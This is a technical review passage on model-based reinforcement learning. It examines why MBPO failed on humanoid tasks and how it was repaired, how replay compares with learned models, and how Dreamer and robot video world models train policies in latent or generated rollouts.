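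The drop in variance is weaker evidence than the rise in returns. Suppose a joint angle has a standard deviation of 1 over the whole buffer but changes by only 0.1 in a typical step, and two equally accurate networks each have a typical error of 0.05. If the error is rescaled by the spread of what each network predicts, its variance is 0.25 for the network that predicts changes and 0.0025 for the one that predicts whole states. If the reported variances are in these rescaled units, part of the drop came from the rescaling. The less certain half of the diagnosis is why direct prediction helps so much on these tasks.

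### What the repair fixed

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil call the combination *Fixing That Free Lunch*, or FTFL. They tested both changes, separately and together, on all seven tasks where MBPO had failed, with three runs per setting:

| | Network predicts the change | Network predicts the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs not rescaled | Near random (original MBPO) | Still close to random |
| Outputs rescaled | Modest improvement, low returns | Strong, stable learning on five of seven tasks |

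Neither change is enough alone. This fits the diagnosis, because either noisy states or missing rewards cause errors in the critic, even when the network predicts the other accurately.

In the main comparison, with six runs per task, FTFL learned better than soft actor-critic on all three humanoid tasks and both quadruped tasks. Increasing the model's layers from 200 to 400 units improved results further on some of these tasks. FTFL's changes to MBPO did not reduce performance on the six Gym tasks.

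These results are hard to reconcile with the perfect-model test, because a repaired but imperfect model usually beats soft actor-critic, while exact predictions did not reliably do so. The two sets of tasks overlap only partly, and neither paper resolves the conflict. The comparison with FTFL also uses ordinary soft actor-critic, although the first paper had shown that periodic resets make it much stronger.

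Uncertainty estimates did not replace the repair. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil ran M2AC and MACURA, which discard simulated transitions when the ensemble disagrees, on *humanoid-stand* with one-step rollouts. Both methods stayed at the level of a random policy with the original model but learned with the repaired one. A filter can't correct the predictions it receives, and if every network predicts a reward near zero, the networks agree with one another. M2AC's uncertainty penalty only lowers rewards that are already too low. The test covered a single task without extensive tuning, but it is a clear example of errors that ensembles can't detect because all the networks share them.

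On the hopper tasks, returns still stalled after the repair, even though the predicted rewards no longer collapsed and the variance was lower. The Control Suite's hopper observes the contact force on its foot, which jumps abruptly at touchdown. Each network predicts a single bell curve, so when touchdown on the next step is uncertain, that curve has to cover both "no force" and "large force", and most of it may lie over values that never occur. Removing the contact signal from the observations let FTFL match soft actor-critic on *hopper-stand*. It still fell short on *hopper-hop*, so there must be another problem on that task.

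### Replaying real data instead

Even an accurate model may be no more useful than the replay buffer, which supplies training data with much less computation. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) argue in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* that the buffer is itself a limited model, because it returns the outcome that actually followed a stored state and action. A learned network would return the same outcome if it fitted the data perfectly, and a worse one otherwise. They therefore expected no gain from a learned model that only generates transitions from stored states for an otherwise model-free agent. MBPO with k = 1 nearly fits this description.

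Part of this argument does not apply to MBPO because it pairs each stored state with a new action, but this helps only if the model predicts the outcome correctly.

Van Hasselt and colleagues also show that a model can destabilise the critic where replay would not. In one example, the critic has a single weight w and gives state 1 the value w and state 2 the value 2w. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is zero. From either state, the next state is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and γ is 0.99, so the discounted value of the next state averages 0.99 × 1.5w = 1.485w. If w is positive, an update from state 1 raises that state's value from w towards 1.485w, and an update from state 2 lowers that state's value from 2w towards 1.485w. If the agent samples both states equally often, the decreases outweigh the increases and w shrinks to zero. If more than about 68% of its samples are state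 1, the increases outweigh the decreases and w grows without limit.

Replaying complete recorded episodes at random avoids this problem for the simple critics that the proof covers, because the stored states and transitions come from the same behaviour. A Dyna-style agent takes its states from the buffer and its transitions from the model, so the two may not match. This mismatch can cause divergence even with a perfect model, as in the example. It may be one reason the exact simulator did not consistently help MBPO, although the critic's underestimates were much less extreme in that test.

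The paper's large experiment used 26 Atari games. An agent called SimPLe had learned these games by training its policy entirely in a learned video model. Van Hasselt and colleagues compared its published scores with Rainbow DQN, a model-free agent with a replay buffer, after adjusting Rainbow to learn from little data:

| | SimPLe | Adjusted Rainbow DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Real interactions per game | 102,400 | 100,000 |
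| Source of training transitions | Learned model | Replay buffer |
| Transitions drawn for training | 15.2 million | 3.2 million |

Rainbow matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 interactions and was about 25% ahead by 100,000. It won on 17 of the 26 games. The adjustments to Rainbow were small. It started learning from the buffer sooner, and its targets added up 20 real rewards, instead of 3, before using the critic's estimate. An earlier comparison had favoured SimPLe, largely because Rainbow's settings suited 50 million interactions. The result doesn't measure the effect of the model alone, because the two agents differ in many ways besides the source of their data, but it does show that an untuned baseline can easily make a model look valuable.

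Van Hasselt and colleagues did find that a learned model sped up learning in a small maze when the agent used it to look ahead from its current state and choose its next action. Predicting backwards from stored states instead of forwards also sped up learning, as in Aminmansour and colleagues' experiments.

### Model-free methods catch up

Janner and colleagues' "no model" control was less conclusive for continuous control than it had seemed. Soft actor-critic with many updates on real data fell far short of MBPO on Hopper, but it was not designed for that many updates. Later model-free methods were designed to handle them. REDQ (2021) makes 20 updates per real step and controls overestimation with a large group of critics. DroQ uses less computation by relying on dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, and layer normalisation.

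More recent work relies less on the number of updates and more on network design. CrossQ (2024) uses careful batch normalisation and few updates. *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that CrossQ scores 10,480 on Gym's Humanoid after a million steps, about twice as much as REDQ (5,278) or DroQ (5,380). CrossQ does worse than both on Hopper, so the ranking depends on the task.

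Lyu and colleagues' own method, DR.Q, uses dynamics prediction without generating any data. Its networks learn to predict the reward and a compressed version of the next state, and the actor and critic use the resulting features. Because the actor and critic train only on real transitions, poor dynamics prediction may make the features less useful, but it can't add false transitions to a batch. MR.Q, an earlier method, takes the same approach with a simpler objective.

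The seven hardest Control Suite tasks in their comparison involve a simulated dog or humanoid, and include the three humanoid tasks on which MBPO failed. These are average scores out of 1,000 after a million environment steps:

| Method | Use of a dynamics model | Updates per agent step | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR.Q | Learning features | 1 | 842 |
| FoG | None | 10 | 787 |
| MR.Q | Learning features | 1 | 723 |
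| MAD-TD | Generating 5% of the training data | 8 | 708 |
| BRO | None | 2 | 693 |

The number of updates doesn't determine the ranking. MAD-TD, the only method here that trains on simulated transitions from a learned model, scores 870 on *humanoid-stand*, so a small amount of simulated data doesn't prevent learning on that task. The table doesn't show how much the simulated 5% contributed, and it doesn't include MBPO or FTFL.

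Two agents that rely more heavily on models did worse. TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned model, averaged 465 on these tasks, and DreamerV3, which trains its policy on rollouts from one, averaged 9. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil had cited DreamerV3's state-of-the-art sample efficiency on the Control Suite to show that some Dyna-style agents succeed there. DreamerV3 averaged 714 on the 21 easier tasks, still below DR.Q's 886.

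A learned model can work on the hopper, however. TD-MPC2 scores 952 on *hopper-stand*, level with the best model-free methods, and its 425 on *hopper-hop* is the highest score that Lyu and colleagues report. FTFL's difficulty therefore probably comes from its particular kind of model or the way it uses the predictions.

*D2 Actor Critic* (2025) reports a similar convergence, with a model-free agent closing the gap to the model-based TD-MPC2 on 12 Control Suite tasks without any planning. The agent's actor is a diffusion model that refines a proposed action over several passes, and its critic predicts the whole distribution of returns.

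*EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) then put planning ahead again, reporting the best sample efficiency on both the Control Suite and HumanoidBench, a set of harder humanoid tasks. It averages its return estimates over four dynamics networks and over rollout lengths from 1 to 6. It matched the final overall performance of BMPC, the planner it builds on, with 57% fewer real steps. The comparison included DR.Q but lacked its results on four HumanoidBench tasks, and most of EfficientTDMPC's scores average only four runs per task.

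By mid-2026, the leading results on these benchmarks came from agents that use a model to choose actions or learn features. Neither use requires training the critic on many simulated transitions as if they were real. Dyna-style training may still have room to improve, since FTFL shows that its worst failures came from two details of the model that went unexamined for years. But beating soft actor-critic is no longer enough to show that simulated data is worth using.

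### What it costs to compute

MBPO's slowness may help explain why its failures went unnoticed for so long. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil estimate that the original code would need 104 days on one graphics processor to run six tasks six times each for 500,000 steps, or roughly 14 hours per 100,000 real steps. Their own version needed about four days, or roughly 32 minutes per 100,000 steps. Evers and colleagues' planner takes 47 minutes to make 100,000 decisions on a faster processor, so an efficient Dyna-style agent does not obviously need more compute than a good planner.

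Model-free methods vary just as widely. For each environment step, MBPO updates its critic 20 times on batches of 256 transitions, for a total of 5,120, and its model has to generate 400 new transitions. DR.Q updates its critic once per step with the same batch size, so it processes 256 transitions.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) go much further in *FlashSAC*, a version of soft actor-critic for robots that train in a fast physics simulator. It collects data from 1,024 simulated robots at once and makes two updates, each on 2,048 transitions, for every 1,024 new ones, so its critic processes four transitions per environment step. Larger networks and strict limits on the size of their weights, features and gradients make up for the small number of updates. FlashSAC cut the training time for a humanoid from hours with PPO to minutes, and the humanoid then walked in the real world.

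Kim and colleagues note that learning a dynamics model and planning with it add computation to every step. When a simulator can supply another thousand true transitions almost immediately, there is little reason to spend that computation on inaccurate ones from a model. But a robot like the Mini Wheelbot can't be run as a thousand copies, and it wears out as it learns. For such a robot, a day of computing may be worthwhile to save an hour on the track, but only if the model predicts rewards and next states well enough for the policy to learn from them.

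## How do agents train inside models that predict images or compressed states?

The hopper's 11 numbers contain everything its next step depends on, but a robot with a camera has no such list. A colour image of 360 by 640 pixels contains 691,200 numbers, and a single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving or what is hidden behind the robot's arm. An agent that learns from images therefore has to build its own state before it can predict the next one. A widely used method compresses what the agent has seen into a *latent state*, a much shorter list of learned numbers, and runs the rollouts on these states instead of on images.

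### Why predicting pixels is hard

A simpler design predicts the next image directly and feeds it back as input, as SimPLe did for Atari games. Errors in the predicted pixels then compound. In Talvitie's Shooter game, one misplaced bullseye in a predicted image made whole targets vanish a few steps later.

A pixel loss also gives little weight to small details that decide whether a task succeeds. Suppose a gripper touches a pen in a 10 by 10 pixel patch of a 256 by 256 image. The patch is 0.15% of the image, so a model that gets only the contact wrong has a nearly perfect score, even though the contact decides whether the robot picks up the pen. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) saw this in *GroundedDream* when they continued training a robot video model on pixels. The pixel error kept falling slowly, but the model soon stopped getting better at distinguishing successful action sequences from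 failed ones.

Other pixels, such as those showing leaves moving in the wind, are impossible to predict. The survey *Sensor-Driven World Models for Embodied Intelligence* describes Yann LeCun's proposal to predict abstract representations instead, so that the model doesn't have to account for this noise.

### A state made from images and memory

The best-known agents that train on latent rollouts are the Dreamer series. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3. Its *world model*, the usual name for a dynamics model together with the parts that connect it to observations, has six components:

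| Part | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | Previous memory, code and action | Memory h |
| Encoder | Memory and current image x | Code z |
| Dynamics predictor | Memory only | Predicted code ẑ |
| Reward predictor | Memory and code | Reward |
| Continuation predictor | Memory and code | Whether the episode goes on |
| Decoder | Memory and code | Reconstruction of the image |

The first three do most of the work:

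$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t), \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t).$$

The latent state (h, z) consists of a memory h and a code z. The code is a set of choices from fixed lists that describes what the current image adds to the memory. The memory carries information forward, so if a player in a video game turns away from a tree, h can still record that the tree is there.

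While the agent trains the model on real sequences, every step has an image and the encoder can produce z. In a rollout there is no image, so the predicted code ẑ takes its place. The rollout is sound only if ẑ resembles the code that the encoder would have produced from the real next image. The loss therefore compares the two distributions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \max\!\big(1,\, D_{\text{KL}}(\text{sg}(q)\,\|\,p)\big) + 0.1\,\max\!\big(1,\, D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\text{sg}(p))\big).$$

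The symbol sg marks a quantity that training holds fixed. The first divergence moves the predictor towards the encoder. The second moves the encoder towards the predictor, which makes the codes easier to predict, but it has a tenth of the first's weight. Two things keep the encoder from giving every image the same code, which would be perfectly predictable but useless. The term ℒ_pred requires the model to reconstruct the image and predict the reward and continuation, and the maximum stops training from reducing a divergence further once it falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits).

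Dreamer still learns from pixels, although its rollouts contain none. When Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues blocked different training signals on 14 tasks, they found that performance depended mostly on the reconstruction signal and less on rewards and values. Dreamer can therefore have the same weakness as models trained to predict images. If an object is too small to matter for the reconstruction, the compressed state may omit its position, and no predictor can restore it.

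### Training on imagined sequences

DreamerV3 trains its actor and critic as follows, while it continues to collect real data:

1. It draws real sequences from the replay buffer and encodes them into latent states.
2. From these states it runs the model forward. The actor chooses an action, and the model predicts the next memory, code, reward and continuation flag, until the sequence has 16 states.
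3. It trains the critic and the actor on the resulting sequences.

Dreamer uses branched rollouts, as MBPO does, but its actor trains only on simulated transitions instead of a mix of real and simulated ones. Its critic also trains mainly on simulated transitions, with an extra loss on real sequences weighted 0.3 times as much.

The critic's target is the *λ-return*. With v for the critic's estimate and c for the continuation flag (1 while the episode goes on, 0 at its end), it is

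$$R^{\lambda}_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\Big[(1-\lambda)\,v_{t+1} + \lambda R^{\lambda}_{t+1}\Big], \qquad R^{\lambda}_T = v_T.$$

(The published formula writes v_t in the bracket because of how it numbers the steps. The estimate belongs to the state that follows the reward, as in the Bellman equation.)

The recursion runs backwards from the last state. At λ = 0, the target is one predicted reward plus the critic's estimate of the next state, which is ordinary bootstrapping. At λ = 1, it is the sum of all the predicted rewards plus the critic's estimate at the end. In between, it is a weighted average of the value-expansion targets of every length. If G⁽ⁿ⁾ is the target with n predicted rewards, N steps remain and the episode does not end, then

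$$R^{\lambda}_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{N-1}\lambda^{n-1}G^{(n)} + \lambda^{N-1}G^{(N)}.$$

With two steps left in a sequence, the model might predict rewards of 0 and 1, and the critic might estimate values of 4 for the middle state and 6 for the last. With γ = 0.997, the one-step target is 3.99 and the two-step target is 6.96. At λ = 0.95, the blend of the two is 6.81, so the predicted reward and the later estimate mostly override the critic's low value for the middle state. At λ = 0.5, the blend is 5.47. Raising λ makes the target rely more on the model and less on the critic.

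Even with a high λ, most of the return estimate comes from the critic. DreamerV3 uses γ = 0.997, so if every step earns the same reward, the first 15 steps account for only about 4% of the return, and the critic's estimate at the end of the sequence has to supply the rest.

The actor's update makes an action more likely if its λ-return exceeds the critic's estimate for that state, and less likely otherwise. It also gives the policy a small bonus for randomness. The update doesn't differentiate through the model, so it avoids the exploding gradients that limited Kubo and colleagues' training rollouts to a few steps.

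Nothing in this loop measures whether the model is reliable. DreamerV3 has a single world model, with no disagreement threshold and no penalty for uncertainty. It limits compounding error with short rollouts from real start states, codes that are easy to predict, and a steady supply of new data. Discrete codes may also help, since a sampled code can't be slightly off the way a predicted torso height can, though it can still be wrong.

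DreamerV3 also avoids the scale problem that Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found in MBPO, where large state changes outweighed the reward in training. A separate part of the network predicts the reward by classifying it into value ranges, so the strength of its training signal doesn't depend on the size of the rewards.

### DreamerV3's results

Using the same settings for every task, DreamerV3 matched or beat specialised methods in most comparisons on more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari games, three-dimensional mazes and simulated robots. Each agent trained on a single graphics processor. One exception was Atari with about two hours of play per game, where EfficientZero, which searches with its model before acting, scored highest. In Lyu and colleagues' 2026 comparison, DreamerV3 was far behind newer model-free methods on the hardest simulated humanoid and dog tasks.

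In *Minecraft*, the player explores a randomly generated world made of blocks. To get a diamond, the agent must collect 12 items in order, from logs to an iron pickaxe and finally the diamond, and it earns a reward of 1 for each. All ten training runs found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. According to Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, no earlier algorithm had found diamonds from scratch, without human data or a designed curriculum.

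The experiment used an easier version of the game. The agent could craft an item with a single action, and it could break a block within a few steps instead of holding down the same button for hundreds of steps. An agent that picks at random among 25 actions would choose the same one 400 times in a row with a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰.

### Dreamer 4 and long video generation

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, removed both the simplifications and the interaction. Dreamer 4 learns from recordings of people playing, and never acts in the game until training is over:

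| | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Real data | About 1,400 hours of its own play | 2,541 hours of recorded human play |
| Observations | 64 × 64 image, inventory and health | 360 × 640 image |
| Actions | 25 simplified ones | Keyboard and mouse |
| Training hardware | 1 graphics processor for 9 days | 256 to 1,024 specialised chips |
| Diamonds | Found in every training run | Obtained in 0.7% of episodes |

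Its world model has two billion parameters. A *tokenizer* compresses each frame to 8,192 numbers, about 84 times fewer than the image has, and a transformer predicts the compressed frames one after another. The transformer is a diffusion model. Training mixes the real compressed frame x₁ with random noise x₀,

$$x_\tau = (1-\tau)\,x_0 + \tau\,x_1,$$

and the network learns to undo the mixing. It generates each frame over several passes and, unlike the diffusion models that produce a whole trajectory at once, has to finish that frame before the next, because the policy needs to see a frame before it can choose an action. Errors can therefore compound again, at 20 frames per second.

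Several training methods limit this:

- *Predicting the clean frame.* Networks of this type often predict the difference x₁ − x₀, which contains all the random detail of the noise. Small errors in that detail accumulate from frame to frame. Dreamer 4 predicts x₁ itself, which is more regular.
- *Noise in the past frames.* During training, each frame in a sequence gets its own amount of noise, so the network learns to predict from an imperfect history. During generation, the agent adds a little noise to the frames it has already produced, which makes small flaws in them matter less.
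- *Sequences longer than the memory.* The model can look back 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds, and its long training sequences have 256. If they were no longer than the memory, the model would always see the start of a sequence and might fail once the start was out of sight.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap added their changes one at a time and generated 1,024 videos of 384 frames at each stage. They scored the videos by Fréchet video distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real clips and is lower when the two are more alike:

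| Version, each building on the one before | Frames per second | Distance from real video |
|---|---|---|
| Standard design, 64 passes per frame | 0.8 | 306 |
| 4 passes per frame | 9.1 | 875 |
| Training for large denoising steps | 9.1 | 329 |
| Predicting the clean frame | 9.1 | 326 |
| Measuring the loss on the clean frame too | 9.1 | 151 |
| More weight on frames with little noise | 9.1 | 102 |
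| Complete model | 21.4 | 57 |

Predicting the clean frame had almost no effect until the loss was also computed on the clean frame. Reversing both changes raises the complete model's distance from 57 to 124. But this distance is computed on 16-frame clips, or 0.8 seconds, so it is a poor measure of whether events remain consistent over the full 19 seconds.

In a second, more direct test, a person tried to complete 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, by playing inside each model. The person completed 14 in Dreamer 4's model and 5 in the larger version of Oasis, an earlier *Minecraft* model. In Oasis, a player who placed a few blocks would soon see a large structure that nobody had built. The weaknesses of Dreamer 4's model include a memory of under ten seconds and inventory items that sometimes change on their own.

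### Learning to find diamonds from recordings

After training the world model, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap add a policy that copies the recorded actions and a reward model that detects when a task is complete. The policy then trains inside the world model, starting each rollout from a recorded situation. The critic again learns from λ-returns. The paper gives no length for these rollouts.

Three choices guard against an overly favourable simulation. A penalty for moving away from the copied policy keeps the policy near situations that the recordings cover. The actor's update uses only the sign of the difference between the λ-return and the critic's estimate. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap chose this to balance tasks with different rewards, but it should also stop one overestimated return from dominating an update. Finally, half of the later training data consists of sequences in which a player completes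 a task, and the dynamics model trains only on the other half, which isn't selected for success. A model trained mostly on successes would learn to predict success too often.

The practice mattered most for the difficult items, as 1,000 test episodes of 60 minutes each showed:

| Item obtained | Copying, from a pretrained vision-language model | Copying, from the world model | After practice in the world model |
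|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 76.7% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ingot | 22.5% | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 11.2% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

The iron pickaxe result is solid evidence that the simulated practice helped, though the agent obtained only seven diamonds in 1,000 episodes. Practice also cut the average time to an iron pickaxe from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. For the early items, imitation learning with the world model's internal features was enough without simulated practice. A fixed list of tasks, from collecting ten logs to mining for diamonds, also helped the agent with long-term planning by setting which task it attempted next.

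These results relied on recordings with known keyboard and mouse actions, which are much scarcer than plain video. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap therefore trained versions of the model on all the video but only some of the actions. On one measure of image accuracy, 100 hours of actions gave 85% of the benefit of all 2,541 hours, and 10 hours gave 53%. A model could perhaps learn most of its physics from ordinary video and then need only a little data from a particular robot.

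The survey *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* compares this recipe with the training of large language models, which also learn from a large dataset first and then improve by reinforcement learning on text they generate. It notes that a language model's policy and world model are the same network. The comparison fits compounding error only loosely. When a language model writes a word, the next state is the old text plus that word, so it is known exactly. Model error arises only if the language model also has to predict how something else, such as a website or a user, would respond.

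### When a convincing video is wrong

Robotics researchers now use similar video models to improve *vision-language-action models*, which are policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Suppose the gripper closes just beside a cup and rises. The video model may show the cup rising with it, because that is what usually happened in its training videos. The policy then receives images of a successful grasp, moves the cup to the shelf in the generated video, and is rewarded even though the gripper missed.

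A model that produces better-looking video isn't necessarily better at telling successful action sequences from failed ones. Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested Self Forcing, a method that trains a video model on its own output to match the look of a stronger model's video. It roughly halved a standard measure of image error, from 20.2 to 10.5, but the chance that a successful action sequence scored higher than a failed one fell slightly, from 71.2% to 69.9%. Two models without physical correction also overestimated how often policies would succeed, especially the weaker policies.

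Their own method, GroundedDream, adds physical correction in three ways:

1. The training data include failed attempts by the policy as well as successful demonstrations.
2. The model trains on its own predictions, much as in Venkatraman and colleagues' Data as Demonstrator. It starts from a recorded image, follows the recorded actions over four chunks of video, and predicts each chunk from the last image it generated.
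3. A separate scoring network compares the generated and recorded videos. It sees them as features from V-JEPA 2, a pretrained video encoder whose features reflect how a scene changes more than how it looks. The scorer learns to tell the two apart, and the gap between their average scores estimates the Wasserstein distance. The video model then trains to shrink the gap over all four chunks together.

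Judging the chunks together helps because the evidence often comes late. The fingers may hide the cup at the moment of contact, so whether they hold it becomes clear only during the lift. With all three parts, the chance of ranking a success above a failure rose to 84.9%, and the average error in an object's position fell from 9.0 to 5.5 pixels. Without the scoring network, the figures were 79.1% and 8.1 pixels, so failure data and self-training accounted for over half of the improvement in ranking but little of the improvement in position. Training over eight chunks instead of four gave no further improvement, which fits Talvitie's advice to keep such training rollouts short.

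The policy then practises in the frozen model. Unlike Dreamer, it has no critic. Each rollout runs through the whole task, and a reward model judges from the video whether it succeeded. In the comparisons with a simulator, rollouts lasted 12 seconds, or 26 for a task with several stages. The agent runs a group of rollouts from the same starting image and computes

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R + \eta},$$

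where R̄ and σ_R are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and η is a tiny constant. If two of eight rollouts succeed with a reward of 1, their actions get an advantage of 1.73, and those in the failed rollouts get −0.58. This avoids false critic values at the end of a rollout, but the video has to stay correct for the entire task. If an optimistic model shows all eight succeeding, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing.

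Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested the result on a real two-armed robot that had to right a bottle, grasp a pen, stack cups and insert a test tube. They adapted the world model with 80 recorded trajectories from the robot. Over 50 trials per task, practice in the corrected model raised the average success rate by 20 percentage points over the starting policy, compared with 8 points for practice in the uncorrected model. With 200 trials per policy, chance would typically shift that 12-point gap by about 5 points, so the correction probably helped. The researchers acknowledge that the model stays fixed while the policy changes, so the policy may move into situations absent from the model's training data.

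### Using the model only where it matters

*WISE* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rollouts short and uses fewer of them. A small network uses the camera images to identify moments when the robot is interacting with an object. At each of these moments, the policy proposes several chunks of actions, and the video model predicts a limited number of chunks ahead for each proposal. A reward model scores the progress in the predicted video.

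The agent simulates every proposal twice. It discards the whole group if the two runs rank the proposals differently, if their scores vary too much, or if all the proposals score about the same. The policy then trains only on the first chunk of actions, paired with the real image that preceded it, so generated images influence which actions the policy learns but are never used as its training inputs.

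On three simulated tasks, this selective approach averaged a 68.3% success rate with 2.6 hours of computation. Simulating from every candidate moment took 11.5 hours and averaged 60.4%. Choosing the same number of moments at random averaged 59.1%, so the improvement came from which moments the agent simulated, not just from simulating fewer of them.

On a real robot, the method improved two starting policies, π₀ and π₀.₅, as the table shows. The last row is from *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), which also refines a policy with feedback from a world model. Every figure is an average over four tasks.

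| Study and starting policy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, π₀ | 60.0% | 77.5% |
| The same policy under changed conditions | 42.5% | 68.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, π₀.₅ | 61.3% | 77.5% |
| The same policy under changed conditions | 50.0% | 71.3% |
| *Achieve What You Imagined* | 43.4% | 75.1% |

The changed conditions included different lighting, object positions, distracting objects and wording. Zhang and colleagues' results for single tasks are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 trials each, so a gain of 20 points on one task may mean four more successes. The results point in the same direction across tasks and policies, which is more convincing than any single figure.

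*WorldSample* (2026) is closer to MBPO, because it adds generated transitions to reinforcement learning that continues on the real robot. It reports higher final success than competing methods with less real-world training. One of those methods, WMPO, trains its policy in a video model and averaged 69% success over five tasks, with a range of 23% to 90%. The pretrained video model in *WorldSample* did poorly on the target robot until the researchers adapted it with data from that robot.

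Purely latent models can also fail to distinguish success from failure. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldGuide*, point out that expert demonstrations contain few failures, so models trained mainly on them may encode a firm grasp and a near miss as nearly the same latent state. They train on matched pairs of successes and failures to push those states apart.

### Measuring error in a latent space

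If a model predicts that the hopper's torso will be at 1.20 metres and the torso is actually at 1.21, the error is one centimetre. An error in a latent state has no physical unit. If we multiply every latent number by ten and rescale the networks that read them to match, the agent behaves exactly as before, but its prediction error is ten times larger. A small latent error therefore doesn't show that a model is accurate, and errors in two different latent spaces can't be compared directly.

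In Timor and colleagues' return bound, the error and the Lipschitz constants both depend on the representation. A smoother latent space amplifies errors less, but they caution that it may also make each prediction less accurate, so the bound does not necessarily improve.

They connect smoothness to a method called *temporal straightening*, which trains the latent state to move in nearly a straight line. Let v(z) = f(z) − z be the change that the model predicts in one step. If v has a Lipschitz constant of at most ε, with ε between 0 and 1, then successive changes satisfy

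$$1 - \cos\big(v(z_t),\, v(z_{t+1})\big) \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

At ε = 0.1, the direction can turn by at most about 6 degrees per step. Nearly straight paths should be easier to extend, but straightness alone doesn't show that the path leads to the right place.

The choice of latent space can change results a good deal. When Liu, Zhu and colleagues gave their scoring network the video generator's compressed frames instead of V-JEPA 2's features, the chance of ranking a success above a failure fell from 84.9% to 79.3%, which was hardly better than with no scoring network.

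An error can also go undetected because the latent state omits the relevant fact. Wang and colleagues note that two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something the agent needs to know to act safely. For example, an encoder might assign the same latent state to a clear path and one with a hidden obstacle. The predictor could then have no measured error, because its predictions are compared only with the output of an encoder that has lost the same information. Decoding the state into an image can reveal some omissions, but the decoder can also fill in plausible details missing from the state.

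### Why large models rarely come in ensembles

MACURA, Infoprop and NEUBAY all depend on comparing several networks, which is practical when each has a few hundred units per layer. But five copies of Dreamer 4's world model would have ten billion parameters, and training even one took hundreds of chips. Generating rollouts also takes a lot of computation. *Horizon Imagination* (Cohen, Nabati and colleagues, 2026) describes current diffusion world models as too computationally demanding for control, because they need either very large networks or a long series of passes. Its method saves time by removing noise from several future frames in parallel.

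Estimating uncertainty is still practical with smaller latent models. Evers and colleagues' planner averages over four dynamics networks, and the agent in *Uncovering Untapped Potential in Sample-Efficient World Model Agents* (2025) explores to reduce its world model's epistemic uncertainty. Dreamer 4 and GroundedDream instead each use a single video model, with measures that make its errors rarer or less harmful.

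Zhang and colleagues' double simulation is a check that takes less computation, but it measures something different. Two samples from one model differ when the model assigns high probability to several outcomes. If its training data included no slipping cups, both samples may show a firm grasp, and the missed grasp will be counted as a success.
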